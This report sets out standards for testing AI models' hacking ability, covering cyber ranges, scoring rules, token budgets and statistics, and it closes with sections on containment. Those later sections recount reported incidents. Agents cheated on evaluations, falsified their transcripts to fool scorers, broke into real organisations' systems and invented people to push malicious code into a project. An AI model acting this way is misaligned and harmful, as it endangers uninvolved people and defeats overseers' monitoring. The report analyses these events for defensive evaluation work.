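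The range took five months to design, build and secure, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of model use. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A dozen runs would cost a few thousand dollars at most. Nearly all the expense of a range is in building it, which is a good reason for governments to share ranges.

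The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected models to take much longer to break the range. The institute's technical report includes many caveats, which Zorz (2026) set out in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards. One set of Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked updates from September onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old equipment. A mistake in the router's settings also let the model reach protected systems without first breaking into the machines meant to block it.

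The router mistake made the test easier than its designers intended. The result still has some value, because real networks also contain mistakes that their administrators don't know about. But Zero Energy no longer represents the well-configured network it was meant to. A standard should require testers to check which routes the agents took and to repeat the runs if a fault in the range gave them a shortcut.

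### Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index

For *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), Booz Allen, a large US government contractor, tested 18 American and Chinese models and combined two kinds of test in one score. One part of the score measures how well a model finds planted and unknown flaws in compiled programs without seeing the source code. The other measures how far it gets through seven stages of an attack on a live company network, with and without login details. Booz Allen awards points based on the network's logs and ignores the model's report of what it did, which is a strength of the scoring.

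The Cyber Weapon Index is the simple average of a model's scores for finding flaws and carrying out an attack. In the original ranking, Claude Mythos came first with scores of 74 and 86, giving it an index of 80. The average is useful for ranking models but makes a poor threshold, because a model that scores 90 and 10 gets the same index as one that scores 50 and 50. The first model might be excellent at finding flaws but unable to move through a network. Drafters worried about a gang attacking a hospital would want only the attack score.

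The headline finding also needs care because Booz Allen counts one model as able to carry out the full attack but says four gained full control of the network's domain, which is roughly the attack's final stage. The other three may have done so only when they had login details. All but one of the 18 models got into the network.

The August 2026 edition has an addendum with tests of newly released models. Booz Allen left the original report unchanged and notes where the new rankings replace the old ones, so anyone citing a rank has to specify which set it comes from.

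Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It sells cyber and AI services to the US government, and its report urges the United States to speed up AI-driven defence and to master AI for attack. The log-based scoring makes the results harder to dismiss as marketing, but a regulator should still want someone without a commercial interest to reproduce them before relying on the index.

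### What a high score supports

David Slater, co-founder of the testing company Armadin, told Axios in July that existing tests measured "the most bare bones fundamentals". He thought the field was very far from knowing whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Armadin sells such testing. His remark is also partly out of date, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that same month and Astra has since found unknown flaws in real products. Models can clearly do some real damage outside a test, but the scores can't yet predict how often an attack would work, or against whom.

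The biggest gap is the lack of human defenders. Zero Energy ran automated protection software on its machines, but nobody monitored or responded to the alerts. Irregular's results suggest that this matters. In its suite of small single-skill challenges, Astra scored 100% on exploiting flaws, up from 85% for Sol, but 52% on avoiding detection, up from 51%. A range that ignores stealth will therefore exaggerate the progress between the two models.

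Adding "active defenders" to a range would not settle the matter, because defenders vary so much. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes how the US cybersecurity agency CISA sent human testers to attack two critical infrastructure organisations at the same time. Staff at one caught the first malicious file and took affected machines off the network within 2 to 20 minutes, while nobody at the other responded. The testers took over the whole Windows domain at both organisations.

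A standard could therefore require two versions of each range, one where nobody reads the alerts and one where a defender isolates a suspicious machine within, say, ten minutes. Comparing the two scores would be more informative than looking at either alone. If a model succeeds in 90% of runs on the first version but only 20% on the second, hiring people to watch the alerts is a good protection against it. If it still succeeds in 85% on the second, the developer has a much stronger reason to withhold it from release.

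Much of the disagreement over Astra comes from the word "hardened". Irregular found that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", but UK AISI said its Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's view that the model is Critical, a rating whose definition refers to hardened targets. These findings are compatible if the two testers mean different things by the word. Zero Energy had one important set of protections turned off, and in one of Irregular's successful browser attacks the testers had disabled a layer of defence that ordinary users have. A standard should list the defences that must be running instead of calling targets "hardened".

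Results from a range may not carry over to real networks. Most organisations use cloud services, which Zero Energy left out, and have employees who make mistakes, which would presumably help an attacker. The direct way to check is to run the same agent on a range and then, with permission, on the real networks of several organisations. UK AISI said in April that it would track how AI-assisted security tests perform on real systems. Until there are many comparisons between ranges and real networks, a range score is best read as evidence about networks that resemble the range.

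A success is also stronger evidence than a failure. An agent that takes over a network has shown that it can do so under those conditions, but one that fails may have been held back by a small budget, poor tools or an irrelevant obstacle like the one in Cooling Tower. A high score can therefore justify a safeguard on its own, but a low score can justify a release only if the testers have ruled out those other causes.

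### The model or the whole system

Each of these tests measures a model working through software and with tools, so the score depends on those as well as on the model. Booz Allen argues that risk should be assessed for the full system, and that testing models in isolation materially understates the danger.

Lee and Brumley tested each model with the same simple software, then with coaching during the task, and then with the developer's own tools. GPT-5.5 exploited a V8 flaw to run its own code only when it had OpenAI's tools. Coaching helped some models and hurt others. The tools didn't close the gap between models, since Mythos Preview exploited 18 flaws without any special software.

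Teams of agents can make a larger difference. In an Anthropic experiment described in CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026), agents working separately found 21 vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects, while agents that coordinated found 266. The coordinated agents used about four times as many tokens (27 million, compared with 6.5 million) but found nearly thirteen times as many vulnerabilities, so the extra tokens can't easily explain the whole difference.

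The information that testers supply also matters. The security company XBOW found that access to the running website mattered more than access to its source code. XBOW also judged Mythos Preview to be excellent at finding flaws but less effective at exploiting them. But Epoch AI's review found a clear jump in exploitation and an uncertain gain in finding flaws, and the ExploitBench results fit Epoch's view. The most likely reason for the conflict is that XBOW concentrates on web applications, where writing an exploit is very different from writing one for a browser engine. "Exploitation" may therefore be too broad a category for a threshold.

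Whether to test the model or the whole system depends on what the result will be used to decide. To compare two models, testers should hold the software and tools constant. To decide whether a release is safe, they should use the best tools that an attacker could plausibly obtain, because the developer controls only the model and the attacker will choose the rest. A standard that requires a single score has to specify which kind of test to use, and developers will usually prefer the one that produces the lower score.

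### Matching the test to the threshold

A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level either by exploiting zero-day vulnerabilities in many hardened systems or by carrying out a new kind of attack from start to finish. No single family of tests covers both. Another common type of threshold is based on how much a model helps novices, and testing that requires a trial with human participants.

| Threshold question | Most suitable test | What it leaves open |
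|---|---|---|
| Is the model too weak to need fuller testing? | Capture-the-flag puzzles | How far a model that solves them all could go |
| Can it attack people who have not installed a published fix? | Exploit benchmarks with recent flaws, such as the rebuilt ExploitBench | Whether it could use the exploit in a longer attack |
| Can it find and exploit unknown flaws in hardened products? | Challenges on real products, such as FrontierCyber | How many successes count as "many" systems |
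| Can it take over a poorly defended network alone, as in the hospital example? | A range with the same missing updates as the likely victims | The effect of cloud services and real users |
| Can it attack a hardened network when given only a goal? | A range like Zero Energy, with all its defences on and people responding | Whether the result holds for larger networks |
| Does it help defenders as well as attackers? | Paired tasks on the same code, such as those in *BountyBench* | How quickly owners install the patches |
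| Does it make a novice dangerous? | None of these; it takes a trial with human volunteers | Whether volunteers behave like criminals |

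## Writing the rules for running, scoring and reporting

After choosing a test, drafters have to specify how to run it. Two laboratories can test the same model on the same hospital network and get different scores because one allowed more tokens, switched off the model's safeguards or counted a shortcut as a success. If the standard leaves these choices open, a developer can choose the options that favour its model, and even honest testers can choose differently without noticing.

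### Model version and safeguards

A product name doesn't identify a model precisely enough. For example, UK AISI tested two saved versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and they had different success rates on The Last Ones. The same version can also perform differently depending on which company runs it, because some hosts store the model in a cheaper, less precise form. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to try a few tasks first and to investigate if the results are far from the developer's published scores.

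Safeguards can lower a score without anyone noticing, because a refusal and a failure both count as zero. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) ran the 40 Cybench puzzles ten times each for *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, and the score was unexpectedly low. They read some of the transcripts and found that the agent had declined key steps, often as "too dangerous", or had given up halfway. Searching for words like "sorry" found only a few of these cases, because models refuse in many different ways.

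A test of how dangerous a model is should therefore use a version with the safeguards reduced or removed. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that developers frequently give CAISI such versions. A second run with the safeguards on would show how much protection they add, but it needs a separate score because it measures something different.

### Tools, instructions and feedback

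GPT-5.5 ran its own code in the V8 tests only when it had OpenAI's tools, so a standard has to name the software the model uses or specify how testers should choose it. It also has to specify what feedback the agent gets after submitting an answer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) let six models submit answers repeatedly on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the extra submissions raised the score by 25.2 percentage points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 when it wasn't. On three of the other benchmarks, feedback made no significant difference.

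In its cyber runs, UK AISI told the model whether it had completed the task. This is realistic for a break-in, because an intruder usually knows whether it worked, but less realistic for a search for unknown flaws, where nobody confirms that a suspected flaw is real.

Vague instructions can change what a test measures. In CVE-Bench, an agent has to exploit a particular known vulnerability, for example to make a server stop responding. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* describes how GPT-4o instead flooded the server with random data until it went down, and the scoring program counted this as a success. CAISI's instructions did not say that the agent had to use the vulnerability. They also banned looking up more information about the vulnerability, although CAISI thought it reasonable to download the program's source code, as human researchers do. NIST's *Practices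 for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* prints the old and new instructions side by side. The new ones allow the agent to download the source code but not to look up ready-made exploits, and an attempt fails if it gets the result without using the vulnerability.

Testers who keep adjusting a model's instructions to bring out its best performance can overfit them to the test tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests exploring with two to five tasks, tuning on 70–80% of the tasks, and keeping the other 20–30% for the final score. A laboratory with only one cyber range can't split it like this, so it needs a second one for tuning.

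### The token budget

The token budget may be the most important setting for the rules to specify. In McFadyen and colleagues' analysis, ten models attempted 71 of UK AISI's capture-the-flag tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and all ten were still improving at the limit. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by AISI and Irregular, reported that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after testers raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

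Changing the token budget can easily move a model across a capability threshold. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, with 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they reach the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. If the threshold were eight hours, these models would fall below it at the smaller budget and above it at the larger one. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a low fixed budget understates the newest models' abilities the most. At the higher budget, the past year's progress looks about 60% faster.

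Drafters can write a rule for when a budget is large enough. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the limit with the score at half the limit:

gain per tenfold increase = (score at limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀ 2

Under one rule, growth in a model's success rate is weak if it is below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Suppose a model solves 60% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 63% with 50 million. Dividing the 3-point gain by 0.301, the base-10 logarithm of 2, gives about 10 points per tenfold increase. The success rate is still rising well above the threshold, so 63% is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

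With a budget of 50 million tokens, UK AISI's runs cost about $10 each on average, and all cost less than $60. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost roughly $3,550. But each doubling of the budget raises the success rate by about the same amount, so further gains become steadily more expensive. Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This usually falls as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong.

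The cheapest point is useful for comparing models, but a safety threshold should use a larger budget, based on what the attacker in the threat model could afford. The hospital gang might have a few hundred dollars for each target, while a state could spend thousands of times as much. As with tools, a good standard would set both budgets. Drafters should also check each test separately, because extra tokens don't help much on some. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, nearly doubling the usual budget added only 0.3 points.

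### Repeated attempts and the choice of measure

Agents often succeed on one run and fail on the next, so a success rate from a few attempts is uncertain. The Wilson interval, a standard statistical formula, gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. If p is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

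For 3 successes in 10 attempts, this comes to (0.492 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. For 6 successes in 10, it is about 31% to 83%. The older version of Mythos Preview scored 3 in 10 on The Last Ones, and the newer version scored 6. The ranges overlap so much that these scores are only weak evidence that the newer version was better, although it was also the only one of the two to finish Cooling Tower.

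Whether ten attempts are enough depends on the threshold. Three successes in ten are enough to show that a model exceeds the hospital threshold of about 7%, because even the bottom of the range is above it. If the threshold were 50%, the same result would be inconclusive, and the standard would need a rule for what happens next. A developer that used the observed rate of 30% would clear the model, while one that needed to rule out danger would use the top of the range and treat the model as over the threshold. With 9 successes in 30 attempts, the range narrows to about 17% to 48%, and both developers would clear the model.

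The definition of success can matter even more. By the formula from the hospital example, a model with a 7% chance on each attempt has a chance of 1 − 0.93^10, or about 52%, of succeeding at least once in ten. Testers often report this kind of figure as "pass@10". Here is how the same model would fare against a threshold of 50% under three scoring rules:

| Scoring rule | Result | Over the threshold? |
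|---|---|---|
| Average success rate per attempt | 7% | No |
| Chance of at least one success in ten attempts | 52% | Yes |
| Chance of at least two successes in five attempts | 4% | No |

The third row uses McFadyen and colleagues' rule for deciding whether a task is within a model's reach. They chose this rule to exclude lucky one-off successes, which makes sense when measuring progress, but a criminal needs only one lucky success. The second row is therefore closest to the actual danger in the case of the hospital gang.

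A standard should require laboratories to run enough attempts to estimate the model's success rate per attempt, and then use that rate to calculate the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. Recording only whether the model solved the range in ten attempts is unreliable. If the model has a 7% chance per attempt, two laboratories that both tested it perfectly would disagree about half the time.

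This calculation works only if the attempts are independent. Suppose two models both average 7% across 100 tasks. The first always solves the same seven tasks and never solves the rest, so it is still at 7% after ten attempts. The second has a 7% chance of solving each task on every attempt, so after ten attempts it will have solved about 52% of them. Testers need to publish results for each task, because the average is the same for both models.

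Running a model more times on one task also doesn't show how it would do on other tasks. NIST's *New Report* presents NIST AI 800-3, statistical guidance from February 2026 that separates "benchmark accuracy", the success rate on the tasks in the test, from "generalized accuracy", the rate on the wider set of similar tasks. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain, and two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, which suggests a true success rate of at least 76% on that range but doesn't show how it would do on another network.

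NIST AI 800-3 recommends that evaluators consider a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model together. NIST tried it on 22 models and three general benchmarks, none of which tested hacking. The method often gave smaller margins of error than simple averages, but it relies on more assumptions. It would suit a large suite of puzzles better than a handful of cyber ranges.

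Testers should choose their measure before they see any results, because the choice can determine the conclusion. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol for registering an evaluation's plan in advance and reporting the results against it. Two of them work at the EU AI Office, which makes the idea more likely to reach regulators.

### Human baselines

Readers can learn little from a score of 40% until they know how a person would do. For example, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, note that Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on chemistry and biology tests only with those of earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved somewhat. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, the model was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the other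 three. Human scores also need careful interpretation, since on one test the experts had answered a harder version than the model had.

Cyber testers usually use the time a person takes to complete a task as the baseline. Some of UK AISI's times are estimates, so readers need to know which ones testers measured. Drafters also should not assume that tasks that are hard for people are hard for models. NIST found only a weak relationship between the difficulty that question writers assigned to science questions and how hard they were for 22 models.

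### Leaked answers

Astra's drop from 100% to 39% on newer browser flaws may partly reflect answers in its training data. Agents can also find answers during the test, which can inflate the score of even a model with no such training data. When CAISI searched its old Cybench logs, it found that GPT-5 had used online solutions to solve challenges in three cases and o3 in one. If each of the 40 tasks gets a single attempt, three leaked answers can raise the score by up to 7.5 percentage points. Agents had also found an answer that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file.

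CAISI now limits its cyber agents to installing software and visiting approved websites. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data they can't have seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, but the programme starts with models that interpret images. A cyber standard could at least require testers to state when each task became public and when the model's training data ends.

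### Cheating

Models can also cheat without leaked answers. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reported that every model it checked had sometimes tried to break the rules of its cyber tests. Some attacked systems that weren't the target, and others probed the testing software for the answer. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI checked five models, and GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating was 14.1%. AISI treats its figures as minimums because its automated monitor may miss cases. It also reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and believes that no successful cheating has inflated them.

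Even when testers catch the cheating, they still have to decide how to score it. METR (2026) faced this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and estimated the length of task that the model could finish half the time:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
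| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The safest rule is probably to count cheating as failure in the main score and report the other figures beside it. Hacking tests also need a separate description of each successful cheat, because a model that fails the task by breaking into the grading server instead of the target has still shown hacking skill.

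Asking the model whether it cheated doesn't work well. In UK AISI's experiments, models described their attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. CAISI uses AI reviewers to search the transcripts, and people check what the reviewers flag. The AI reviewers became more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution and used several at once. Reviewing transcripts this way depends on complete records. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, a 2026 paper, names missing instructions, actions or outcomes as the most common obstacle.

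### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave differently than in real use. It might refuse fewer requests because nothing is at stake, or underperform to look safer. The clue can be as small as one word. Dubois and colleagues recall that in AgentHarm, a test of harmful requests, error messages showed the model a file path containing the word "benchmark". People discovered this only later.

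METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment but did not estimate how much this changed the score. Nobody seems to have published such an estimate for a hacking test. Testers could make one by running the same tasks with and without obvious clues that the model is being tested, then comparing the results. Until then, they can report how often the model mentions being in a test, although a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

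Clear rules make it harder to hide from a model that it is being tested. In its new CVE-Bench instructions, CAISI tells the agent that a rule-breaking attempt "will be judged a failure", which strongly hints that the agent is being graded. Clear rules are usually still worth it in a test of ability, because an ambiguous rule has already produced wrong scores. A test of whether a model would attack on its own initiative needs to look less like a test.

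### NIST's benchmark guidance

NIST AI 800-2, the draft on automated benchmark evaluations, covers many of these settings. NIST wants testers to design a procedure that lets them compare models, resembles real use and controls costs, and to look for errors as they run it. When they report, they should calculate the uncertainty, share details and data, and limit their claims to what the evidence supports. The draft treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

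CAISI collected comments by email for 60 days and said it did not plan to publish them, though the law might require disclosure. Some commenters published their own. Civil rights groups commended the draft in their March 2026 *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asked for guidance on evaluations used for certification, since insurers and regulators increasingly rely on the results.

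The most useful published criticism for hacking tests is Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). Its researchers had evaluated 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They objected that the draft treats the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and asked NIST to require repeated runs. They are right about thresholds, because a model with a 7% chance of success will fail a single run 93% of the time, and the tester will learn almost nothing from that failure.

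No final version of NIST AI 800-2 seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and the international guide from July still cites the first draft. NIST AI 800-3, the statistical guidance, has been published in final form. In August, NIST also opened a broader draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), for comment until October 6. It describes a way for organisations to build assessments around their own goals. That flexibility helps a company choose a product, but it makes it harder for two laboratories to compare a model's hacking ability.

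The drafter of a cyber standard could cite AI 800-2 and AI 800-3 for method and then set the numbers those documents leave open, such as the budget and the number of attempts.

### STREAM and a possible cyber version

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist of what developers should disclose about dangerous-capability tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It covers chemistry and biology benchmarks. The developer should report how the test relates to a threat, how testers built and graded it, how they drew out the model's ability, how the model and humans scored, what the developer concluded, and what result would have changed that conclusion. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead.

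STREAM rates how a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a weak test can still get full marks. STREAM can, however, expose choices that change the result. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that asked for one correct answer. This easier format hid o3's improvement, which appeared when the test's makers required every correct answer and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%.

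Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three developers' reports from spring 2025, which predated the checklist. Seven criteria went unmet in every report, including those for giving a sample question and fully describing the elicitation. All three reviewers had helped write STREAM, and some of their judgements were subjective, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalising them.

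McCaslin and colleagues thought it would be relatively straightforward to extend STREAM to cybersecurity, but no cyber version appears to have followed. STREAM covers benchmarks, whereas the most important hacking tests use agents, so a cyber version would need additional questions about token budgets, active defences and how cheating is scored.

### A minimum reporting checklist

A report on a hacking test should give at least the following:

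- The exact model version, the date of the test, the company that ran the model, and which safeguards were on.
- The name and version of the test, any changes to it, the number of tasks, and one sample task with its solution.
- The defences running on the target, and whether anyone responded to alerts.
- The agent's software and tools, its full instructions, its internet access, and any feedback on its answers.
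- The tasks that testers used for tuning, kept separate from those behind the final score.
- The limits on tokens, time and turns, the scores at several budgets, and whether the score was still rising at the highest.
- The number of attempts at each task, the rule for success, the results for each task, and a 95% interval.
- The number, skill and tools of the people in any human baseline, and which of their times are estimates.
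- The dates when the tasks became public and when the model's training data ends.
- The number of attempted and successful cheats, the method for finding them, and the score with cheating counted as failure and as success.
- Any signs that the model recognised the test, and how testers looked for them.
- The threshold, the chosen measure, and the result that would have changed the verdict, all with proof that testers fixed them before the first run.
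- Any details withheld for security, and the name of the outside body that checked them.
- Who paid for the test and who could block publication. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

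## Keeping the tests contained

In a hacking test, testers instruct an AI agent to break into a computer system. Testers who want to see the agent's full ability first switch off the safeguards that would normally stop it, so only the test environment keeps it out of real computers. That environment is usually a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with little or no connection to the outside. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during tests, and a serious standard now has to cover containment.

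Even rare break-ins matter because developers run these tests so many times. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, the model broke into real systems. A tester who read a few hundred transcripts would very probably have seen none of the six.

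### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On July 8, OpenAI began running the ExploitGym benchmark with tens of thousands of agents and intended to isolate them from one another and from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents began exchanging messages through an internal service that did not keep its users separate. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked.

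Many of these agents had an impossible task, because the flaw they had to exploit did not allow a break-in. Within hours they found another way to produce the right answers. But they believed the scorer would check their transcripts and reject improperly obtained answers, so they looked for a way to fool the scorer. OpenAI had apparently never built that check. If OpenAI had removed the impossible tasks beforehand, most of these agents would have had much less reason to cheat.

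The agents also worked out how to falsify the records of their commands. METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The checks for cheating in the previous section all depend on transcripts, so testers need a second log that the agent can't alter. METR's account is limited because OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove non-public information. The account also does not cover a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

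OpenAI responded by pausing work in its research clusters that could run code or reach the internet, and later restored code execution in a more restricted form, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that the company extended its monitoring to more of its models' tool use. OpenAI applied the strictest controls to Astra and other cyber work, and kept many workloads paused until it could move them to better environments.

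### Anthropic's four cases and a shared test partner

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It found three cases that month and a fourth in August that the first search had missed. All four happened in capture-the-flag tests that Irregular had built. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew. The instructions also didn't say which systems the models could attack.

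| Model | Who was affected | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside organisations | Broke in after it had been unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with the same name as the fictional target | Recognised the company as real and carried on, in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that ran a malicious package it had published, one of them a security company's | Kept insisting that it was in a simulation |
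| Internal research model | One company, after the model had scanned about 9,000 targets | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day it found the first signs. On July 27 it notified Irregular and the three organisations then known to be affected. The two it reached had not noticed anything. The Opus 4.6 case happened in January and went undiscovered for about seven months, so testers can't rely on victims to alert them.

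Anthropic first described the cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, a judgement based largely on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It withdrew that judgement in September. Its researchers had replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer evidence that the internet was real, and the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

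The problem persists in newer models. In a simulated version of a misconfigured test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain without permission in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The rates may differ on real networks, but testers can't assume that the next model will respect its limits.

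OpenAI (2026) disclosed on August 4 that one of its models had also attacked a real website during an Irregular test. Here too, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real one, and the test environment had internet access. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that the access was unintentional. The firm paused the evaluations and added safeguards. Several developers hire Irregular, so a single mistake in its set-up can expose outsiders to all of their models.

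Meta and Google confirmed cases of their own. CNN reported Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

### UK AISI's incident and restart

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing two cyber ranges in late July, using seven models and 122 runs. It had left the internet connection open on purpose so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. On July 28 its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Within about an hour of discovering the cause, AISI had stopped the runs and isolated the machines.

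The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Nine of those runs were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5, and the tenth was a run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the Mythos 5 figure. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no real-world harm, but conceded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

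This incident seems unlikely to have been a stunt to show off powerful products, though the law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators wondered whether the summer's incidents were. UK AISI has no model to sell, the report embarrassed it, and GitHub, which hosted the project, confirmed that some of the activity had broken its terms of service.

The institute blamed several weaknesses. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Nothing monitored the evaluation itself while it ran. The instructions listed the networks that the agents could attack and some that they couldn't, but set no rules for using the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Earlier in July the institute had written about using frontier models to search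 its research platform for misconfigurations, but such a search finds mistakes, and the institute had allowed open internet access deliberately.

UK AISI's response is the best available model for a tester in the same position, because it set conditions for restarting and then reported on them. The steps were:

1. It stopped all related evaluations, isolated the machines and cut off internal access to its most capable models.
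2. It reviewed every run with automated scans and expert readers, looking for other cases.
3. It notified GitHub, helped to remove what the agent had left there, and contacted the other people affected.
4. It published its findings on August 4, a week after the alert, and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations.
5. It named three changes that it would make before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring that can flag or block an action as it happens, and a redesign of the evaluations and their environments.
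6. It made the changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre and resumed most evaluation activity around October 1, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports.

Evaluators now need a specific reason to allow internet access, and they also check that each task can be solved by the intended route. UK AISI describes these changes as a first phase, and its use of "most" implies that some tests were still paused. The pause lasted about two months, and developers may release several models in that time. Under a standard, testers should therefore have a second, simpler set of tests that they can keep running while they repair the main one.

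UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 12, 2026) argues that AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that dangers now appear during development, so a test just before release would come too late for them. AISI is not trying to impose requirements on developers, but it hopes the resulting best practice could later inform formal standards.

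Eleven days later, AISI (2026) stated that the environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. A containment standard should start from this principle, and the accompanying experiments give a good reason why. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often attacked in simulated versions of the incident, even where it answered, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

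### What realism and isolation each cost

Cutting off internet access makes a test safer but can lower the score, because real attackers look things up and download tools. A model that would take over the hospital's backup server in 10% of real attempts might manage only 4% in a sealed range, and so fall below a 7% threshold that it should have exceeded.

An open internet connection also distorts scores, usually upwards. Agents can find leaked answers, as CAISI's agents did on Cybench, and they can help one another. In the UK AISI incident, one agent left accounts and instructions on a public site, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol picked up a login token that another developer's model had left exposed. When one agent's work helps another, their attempts are no longer independent. If the first three of ten runs fail, the fourth succeeds, and the last six reuse its solution,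 the laboratory records a 70% success rate for a model that may succeed only 7% of the time without help.

Testers can recover much of the lost realism without allowing full internet access. They can copy the tools an attacker would want into the sandbox before the run, or allow access to only a short list of approved websites. People are harder to replace, because a test of whether an agent can trick an employee needs either volunteers who have agreed to be targets or simulated employees, who may be easier or harder to fool than real ones.

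Very realistic replicas can also lead a model to mistake the real internet for a copy. Anthropic's internal research model spent a long time checking whether its internet connection was real, and wrongly concluded that it was on a complete copy of the internet. That conclusion will become more reasonable as replicas improve, which is another reason safety should not depend on the model recognising whether it is in a replica.

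For most thresholds, isolation with a good supply of tools is the better default. If the score is wrong, it is probably somewhat too low, and testers can estimate by how much by giving the agent more tools and seeing whether it does better. Open access risks harming people who never agreed to take part, and the score may still be wrong.

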